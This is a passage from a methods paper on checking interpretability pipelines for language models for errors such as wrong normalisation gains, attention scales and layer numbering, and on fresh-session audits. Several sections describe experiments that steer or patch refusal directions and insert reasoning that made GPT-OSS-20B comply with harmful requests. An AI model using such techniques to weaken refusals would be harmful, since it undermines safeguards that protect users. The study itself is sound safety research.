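No single test finds all of these errors. Each test compares two things that should agree, so it misses a mistake that affects both in the same way. It also misses mistakes in code that it never runs. A researcher can start with the tests that need little computing, then narrow down where any fault lies.

### Reading the conventions

The model's code and configuration file show how the weights file stores the RMSNorm gain and where each block normalises. They also show which number scales the attention scores, whether the model caps those scores, and which activation function the MLPs use. The library's code shows whether it folds gains into other weights, how it numbers layers, and whether it normalises the last hidden state before returning it. Libraries can change weights or override options during loading, so a researcher should also inspect the loaded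 model.

Reading the code does not reveal a wrong number in the configuration file, such as the 224 in an early file for Gemma 2 9B. It also misses errors in code that the program runs but the researcher did not read. Someone who checked GPT-2's eager attention code would have found the correct scaling, but a faster backend did not apply it.

### Comparing final logits with a reference

The next test runs the same tokens through the research code and a reference implementation, both in 32-bit precision, and compares the scores at every position. Using the same token IDs prevents differences in tokenisation from being mistaken for errors in the model. But the test then misses a start token that the pipeline fails to add, so the researcher should compare the two programs' token lists separately.

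Comparing log-probabilities can detect errors that comparing top-ranked tokens or correlating logits would miss. Suppose the reference produces logits of 4, 2 and 1 for three tokens, and the research code doubles the final normalised state, producing 8, 4 and 2. The same token ranks first and the two sets of logits correlate perfectly, but the leading token's probability rises from 0.84 to 0.98 and the third token's log-probability falls by 2.85. Comparing log-probabilities also avoids a false alarm when a library deliberately subtracts a constant from every logit, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

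The length and number of test texts also affect which errors a comparison can detect. In a standard causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the scale. A comparison at that position cannot detect a wrong attention scale, and a short text may show only a small difference. A small number of texts can also miss rare failures. If the top token matches in all 50 cases, the true mismatch rate could still be about 6 per cent, because the upper 95 per cent confidence limit after $n$ matches and no mismatches is roughly $3/n$.

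The saved activations can be wrong even when the logits match perfectly on long texts. For example, if the code doubles the whole residual stream just before the final RMSNorm, the normalisation cancels the doubling and the logits stay the same, but the saved activations are twice as large as they should be.

A mistake in analysis code does not change the model's logits, so the code needs its own test. A researcher can rebuild the logits from the saved final state and compare them with those of an ordinary run. In this test, Ruscio and Thompson's doubly normalised states gave the same top token as the ordinary run in only 16 to 88 per cent of cases across their eight main models.

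TransformerLens has a model verification tool that automatically checks a model loaded through the library against Hugging Face's version. A pass is evidence that the library handles that model correctly with the settings tested. The tool does not test the researcher's own hooks, averaging or readout, and a pass may not apply to a model loaded with different options. TransformerBridge uses the weights and configuration that Hugging Face distributes, so a wrong value in either would affect both sides of the comparison.

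Two programs can also agree because both contain the same mistake. For example, Hugging Face's configuration and llama.cpp both had the wrong attention scale for Gemma 2 9B. The best reference is therefore the developer's code, or at least a program that did not copy its settings from the same place.

### Finding the first layer that differs

If the logits disagree, or if the study uses intermediate layers, the researcher can compare the residual stream after every layer. For a reference vector $x$ and a saved vector $y$, the relative error is

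$$\frac{\lVert y-x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Rounding errors usually grow gradually with depth, whereas a mistake tends to cause a sudden jump in error at one layer. In that layer, the researcher can compare the normalised input, the queries and keys, the attention scores, the attention weights and the block's output, in that order. The fault is in the first step that differs.

If the first token's activations match at every layer but those of later tokens don't, the likely causes are the attention scale, the cap on attention scores, the mask or the encoding of token positions. A wrong normalisation gain would change the first token as well.

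Cosine similarity alone is too weak for this comparison because it ignores the vectors' lengths, and a dominant coordinate, such as the one in Gemma 2 27B, can hide errors in all the others. The researcher should also compare each coordinate's error with how much that coordinate normally varies between tokens.

To detect a shifted layer number, the researcher can compare each saved layer with every layer of the reference. Each saved layer should differ least from the reference layer with the same number. This test works only if it uses the same file as the analysis and the researcher knows how the reference numbers its layers. It won't detect padding tokens that the code later includes in an average, because the individual activations are correct.

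### Adding up the contributions

A study that attributes an effect to individual heads or MLP blocks can check that their contributions add up to the whole. Let $x_0$ be the embedding, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ what the attention and MLP blocks of layer $\ell$ add to the residual stream, $x_L$ the stream after the last of these layers, and $d$ the direction of interest. The ratio

$$R = \frac{d\cdot\left(x_0+\sum_\ell (a_\ell+m_\ell)\right)}{d\cdot x_L}$$

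should be 1, apart from rounding. This check produced the value of 3.05 that exposed the missing output normalisation in OLMo 3.

Reblitz-Richardson now accepts any result from 0.90 to 1.10, which is a wide range for a sum that should be exact. His corrected OLMo result and his Llama result would both have passed with a tolerance of 1 per cent. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, code could omit a block that supplies 5 per cent of the total and still pass.

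Errors can also cancel in the sum. If attention contributes 0.6 and the MLPs 0.4, code that reports 0.4 for attention and 0.6 for the MLPs still passes, because the total is the same. Comparing the full summed vector with the stream, instead of comparing one projection, makes this less likely, but it doesn't catch code that swaps the labels of two heads, because the vector sum stays the same. A faulty forward pass also goes unnoticed, because the components' outputs still add up to the faulty stream.

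### Testing single operations

A unit test gives one function a small input for which the researcher knows the correct output. For a model that stores the gain minus 1, a good test uses the vector (3, 4) and stored weights of 0. The correct output is about (0.85, 1.13). Code that doesn't add the 1 back returns (0, 0), and code that adds it twice returns about (1.70, 2.26).

The test has to use values for which the likely mistakes would change the result. A test of the attention scale, for example, should use the dimensions of Gemma 2 9B rather than those of GPT-2 Small, where the head dimension equals the width divided by the number of heads. The tolerance should also be tight. Reblitz-Richardson tested his correction for OLMo's output normalisation to within $10^{-9}$. Tests this strict generally need 64-bit arithmetic.

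Researchers can write unit tests for analysis code. For example, a test can use artificial activations that contain a known concept vector, with every padding position set to a million. If the code includes padding in its averages, the result will be far too large.

Random inputs are also a useful check when the expected result is obvious. Hollowell passed random directions through the readout that ranks each emotion's own word among 256,000 tokens. The words ranked near 128,000, as expected by chance, at all three model sizes. The narrower models' better ranks at layer 0 therefore did not come from their width alone. This control would not reveal a wrong normalisation gain, because random directions would rank the words near the middle even with the wrong gain.

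Hollowell tested the effect of the gains separately by repeating the layer 0 readout without the final normalisation. The emotion words remained readable in the 2B and 9B models and unreadable in the 27B models, so an error in the final gains could not have created that contrast. Removing his cleanup of the vectors did change one result, raising the median rank in the tuned 2B model to about 14,800, outside the 10,000 that he counts as readable. An error in the cleanup could therefore have affected his conclusion about that model.

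A unit test can pass incorrect code if its author misunderstood the convention and wrote the wrong expected answer. It can also miss an error that arises only when correct parts are combined, such as the doubled RMSNorm offset when vLLM loaded Gemma files converted by llama.cpp.

### Extracting the activations a second way

The last test repeats the extraction by another path. It can detect errors only in the steps that differ between the two paths. Hollowell, for example, ran the extraction with and without stopping the model early and got identical story vectors. He did this before comparing accelerators, because rounding can also change with how a program groups texts and orders its additions.

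The twin run would not have revealed a wrong gain, a wrong attention scale or a shifted layer number, because both runs used the same model code and averaging. A second implementation that uses another library, the developer's configuration and newly written averaging code would test much more.

The table shows which tests would detect each of ten kinds of error. The entries apply when the researcher compares log-probabilities on long texts, and when the layer-by-layer comparison uses the saved file and measures vector length as well as direction.

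| Error | Logits against a reference | Logits rebuilt from the saved state | Comparison by layer | Sum of contributions | Unit test | What a second path must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm offset wrong in the loaded model | yes | no | yes | no | yes | model loader |
| RMSNorm offset wrong in the logit-lens code | no | yes | no | no | yes | readout code |
| Final state normalised twice in the analysis | no | yes | no | no | only of the whole readout | readout code |
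| Folded unembedding mistaken for the raw one | no | no | no | no | no | loading options |
| Output normalisation missing from attribution | no | no | no | yes | only of a whole block | attribution code |
| Attention scale wrong in the research code | yes | no | yes | no | yes | attention code |
| Attention scale wrong in a shared configuration | no | no | no | no | only with a value from elsewhere | configuration |
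| Saved layer wrongly numbered | no | no | yes | sometimes | no | hook and numbering |
| Padding included in an average | no | no | no | no | yes | averaging code |
| Saved final state multiplied by a constant | no | no | yes | yes | no | saving code |

For the folded unembedding, the most direct check is to read the loading options, since the model's predictions are correct in either form.

### Checking whether the measurement can answer the question

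Code can pass all these tests and still produce a number that doesn't measure what the researcher wants to know. Reblitz-Richardson's calibration paper describes six failures from his research on refusal, and only the threefold attribution error was a coding mistake. Two others concern coordinates so large that unrelated directions look alike. For these, he repeats the measurement after standardising every coordinate. He also checks that standardising doesn't change the conclusion for a model without dominant coordinates, and for OLMo 3 it didn't.

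Another failure came from measuring at an unsuitable token. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether the refusal direction lies within the space spanned by three directions for moral content, so he measured how much of a direction's length falls inside that space. As a positive control, he measured held-out moral directions. At the marker just before OLMo 3's answer, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score for refusal would therefore have been no evidence that refusal lies outside the moral space, because known moral directions also scored low.

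This happens because activations at this marker vary in few dimensions, effectively 14.7 in OLMo 3, compared with more than 40 at the tokens of the request. In a space with $k$ equally important dimensions, a random unit direction has a typical projection of about $\sqrt{3/k}$ onto a three-dimensional subspace. This is 0.45 for $k=14.7$ and would be about 0.03 for $k=4{,}000$.

Reblitz-Richardson at first rejected any position with fewer than 30 effective dimensions. But the measured number can't exceed the number of texts minus 1, so with 64 texts even a healthy position could score between 22 and 29. He now compares the measured number with its value after he shuffles each coordinate independently across texts, which removes the correlations between coordinates. The answer markers of all four models he tested reached only 4 to 8 per cent of this value. Even this rule gives a false alarm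 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, where the moral control scores 0.53 and random directions score 0.48. He therefore decides whether to use a position by comparing the positive control with random directions.

A result can also be uninformative because the outcome is already near its maximum or minimum. When Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched requests in Llama, the patch consistently changed the model's moral judgement, which showed that the patch worked. Its effect on refusal varied erratically enough to suggest a bug, but Llama already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests, so refusal had little room to increase. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio he wanted to estimate ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and he calculated from saved results that no feasible number of requests would narrow it enough.

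The same problem made it look as though inserted reasoning could make GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests but not comply with them. Reasoning in favour of refusal changed the responses to all seven harmless requests, while reasoning in favour of compliance changed none of the responses to seven harmful ones. The asymmetry score was therefore 1.0, and its confidence interval had zero width because resampling identical outcomes always gives the same result. With no changes in seven attempts, the true rate could still have been about 43 per cent. Stronger arguments for compliance later changed six of ten responses, and five of ten in a repeat test.

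Comparing models at the same layer number caused another false result. At layer 16, Llama seemed to respond much more to added harmful content than to its removal, with a score of 0.82, while OLMo scored −0.20. But Llama's answer was already determined by that layer. At layer 12, before either model's answer was determined, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, a gap of 0.26 compared with 1.03 at layer 16. A test of the layer index would have passed because the code read layer 16 as intended.

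He also added a control to an experiment in which steering Llama along a harm direction had changed 23 per cent of replies, apparently showing that the direction affects them. In a later run with 100 requests, the harm direction changed no replies at either of two strengths. For random directions of the same length, the 95th percentile of replies changed was 61 per cent at one strength and 83 per cent at the other. The percentage of changed replies was therefore not specific evidence about harm.

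Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the calibration paper's limits. All six failures come from one research programme, and he demonstrated each on only one or two models. Standardising can remove real structure along with the distortion. The paper includes only failures that somebody caught, so it can't show how many the tests missed.

### Audits by fresh model sessions

In one published paper, the fragility score mostly reflected the length of the activations. Reblitz-Richardson reports that this error went unnoticed in the programme's working sessions, even though the result was reread many times. A later review found it by starting without the history of those sessions. He does not claim that his calibration tests would have caught the error before publication.

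Hollowell routinely used fresh sessions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to check claims. In each of seven audits, a new session received a claim and the relevant files, but nothing from the session that had produced them. It was told to refute the claim by recomputing the result with its own code. Most auditors knew the number they were checking, but a few had to record their own result before opening the file that contained the original. Another fresh session proposed a grade for each claim, and Hollowell made the final decision.

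The audits reproduced every number that the paper takes from the audited files. This is good evidence against arithmetic mistakes, selective reading of the output and copying errors. It is weaker evidence that the activations were extracted correctly, because an auditor who starts from saved vectors can reproduce the geometry even if the vectors came from the wrong layer.

Hollowell acknowledges that using the same model family for the analyses and the audits is another weakness. A fresh session doesn't have access to the earlier session's reasoning, but it may make the same mistakes. For example, both sessions might independently write code that wrongly assumes Gemma 2 stores its gains directly. Using a different model family or a human programmer for the audits would reduce this risk. Inserting known errors into some of the files would show how many the auditors find, which seven successful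 reproductions cannot.

### The last layer of Gemma 2 27B

An unusual result may also be correct, as was the divergent table of cosines at layer 45, the last layer of the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Two results that had passed Hollowell's preset thresholds depended on this layer. Instruction tuning seemed to make the late geometry more stable, by 0.014 on average across the three model sizes, and the 27B base model seemed less stable than the 2B one, by 0.042. Without layer 45, the effect of tuning disappeared and the difference between sizes slightly reversed. Hollowell therefore recommends repeating any comparison that spans a range of layers, leaving out one layer at a time.

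To check whether the divergence was an accident of one run, he wrote down a decision rule, verified the weight files and extracted layers 31, 42 and 45 again with two random seeds. Layer 31 was the control, because he already had reliable vectors for it. The control passed. Its new table of cosines agreed with the old one at 0.9849, and a faultless pipeline would have reached only about 0.9856 because the new extraction used fewer stories.

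The rule was inconclusive at first because it depended on layer 45 being as reproducible as layer 31, and two extractions of layer 45 agreed at only 0.895. A poor match between layer 45 and other layers could therefore have come from noisier measurement instead of a real difference in geometry.

Hollowell corrected the rule by estimating how closely one extraction can match the layer's true pattern. Suppose each table is the true pattern, with variance $V$, plus independent noise with variance $N$. Two extractions then correlate at $r$, and each correlates with the true pattern at $\sqrt{r}$:

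$$r=\frac{V}{V+N}, \qquad \frac{V}{\sqrt{V(V+N)}}=\sqrt{r}.$$

For layer 45, $\sqrt{0.895}$ is about 0.946. The same formula gives 0.9854 for layer 31, almost exactly the 0.9856 he had obtained by sampling stories. He fixed the new rule before looking at the second seed, and the divergence counted as real on both seeds. The second seed is stronger evidence because he made the correction after the rule's first run.

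The reported averages imply that layer 45 correlated with the other six late layers at about 0.84. That is well below 0.946, so noise alone does not explain the divergence. Damaged weight files and an unlucky sample of stories are also unlikely causes. The much milder change in the tuned 27B model counts against a general error in the extraction code. The divergence therefore appears to be a property of the base model, although running the model in independently written software would be a further check.

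The cause is still unknown. In his first study, Hollowell linked the change to Gemma's final normalisation because the average length of the residual stream falls by about 4,100 between layers 42 and 43, but he now leaves the question open. That normalisation runs only after layer 45. The later study also found that length dropped most at the same late transition in both 27B models, although only the base model's geometry changed sharply.

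### What a paper should release

Other researchers can check an extraction most easily if the paper provides a short text, its token IDs, and the model's activations and logits for that text. Anyone with the model could then run the text in other software and find the first layer where the activations differ. The file can be small, since the residual stream of Gemma 2 27B at all 46 layers takes about 0.85 megabytes per token in single precision, or less than 9 megabytes for ten tokens.

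The sample should come with the library versions, the loading options and the attention backend, as well as the details that any file of activations needs, such as the model version and the numbering convention. Naming the settings is not enough. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three evaluation packages with the same nominal configuration, and the scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on a test of truthfulness and 22.7 on a test of social bias. The packages measured different things, since one compared the probabilities of complete answers and another compared those of the letters A to D. "Normalised activations at layer 31" can be just as ambiguous, so the paper should include the code that computed them.

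Hollowell's release allows a fairly complete check. It includes the extraction script, 500 neutral dialogues and each model's average activations on them at every layer. A reader can run the dialogues through different software and compare the resulting averages with the released ones, which would reveal many errors in the model, the hooks or the averaging. The release also contains the audit prompts and reports, and it identifies three scripts that Hollowell rewrote after the original runs. But it does not include the 205,200 stories, only the code and prompts for generating new ones, so other researchers cannot re-extract the emotion vectors from the same texts.

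The saved data should come from as early in the analysis as storage allows. Hollowell provides individual story vectors at the layer he analysed, so readers can recompute the averages and look for outliers, which they could not do with only the final emotion vectors.

Authors should also keep a record of numbers they have withdrawn. Reblitz-Richardson lists each one with its replacement and provides a script that checks whether the data behind his plots match the master copy. Such a record doesn't catch disagreements about what a number means. In his refusal study, submitted at the same time, he still uses the fixed limit of 30 dimensions. He also describes three figures there as independent estimates of the dimension at OLMo 3's answer marker, whereas in the calibration paper he treats them only as a consistency check. He calculated one of the three, $\sqrt{3/14.7}$, from the measured dimension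 itself.
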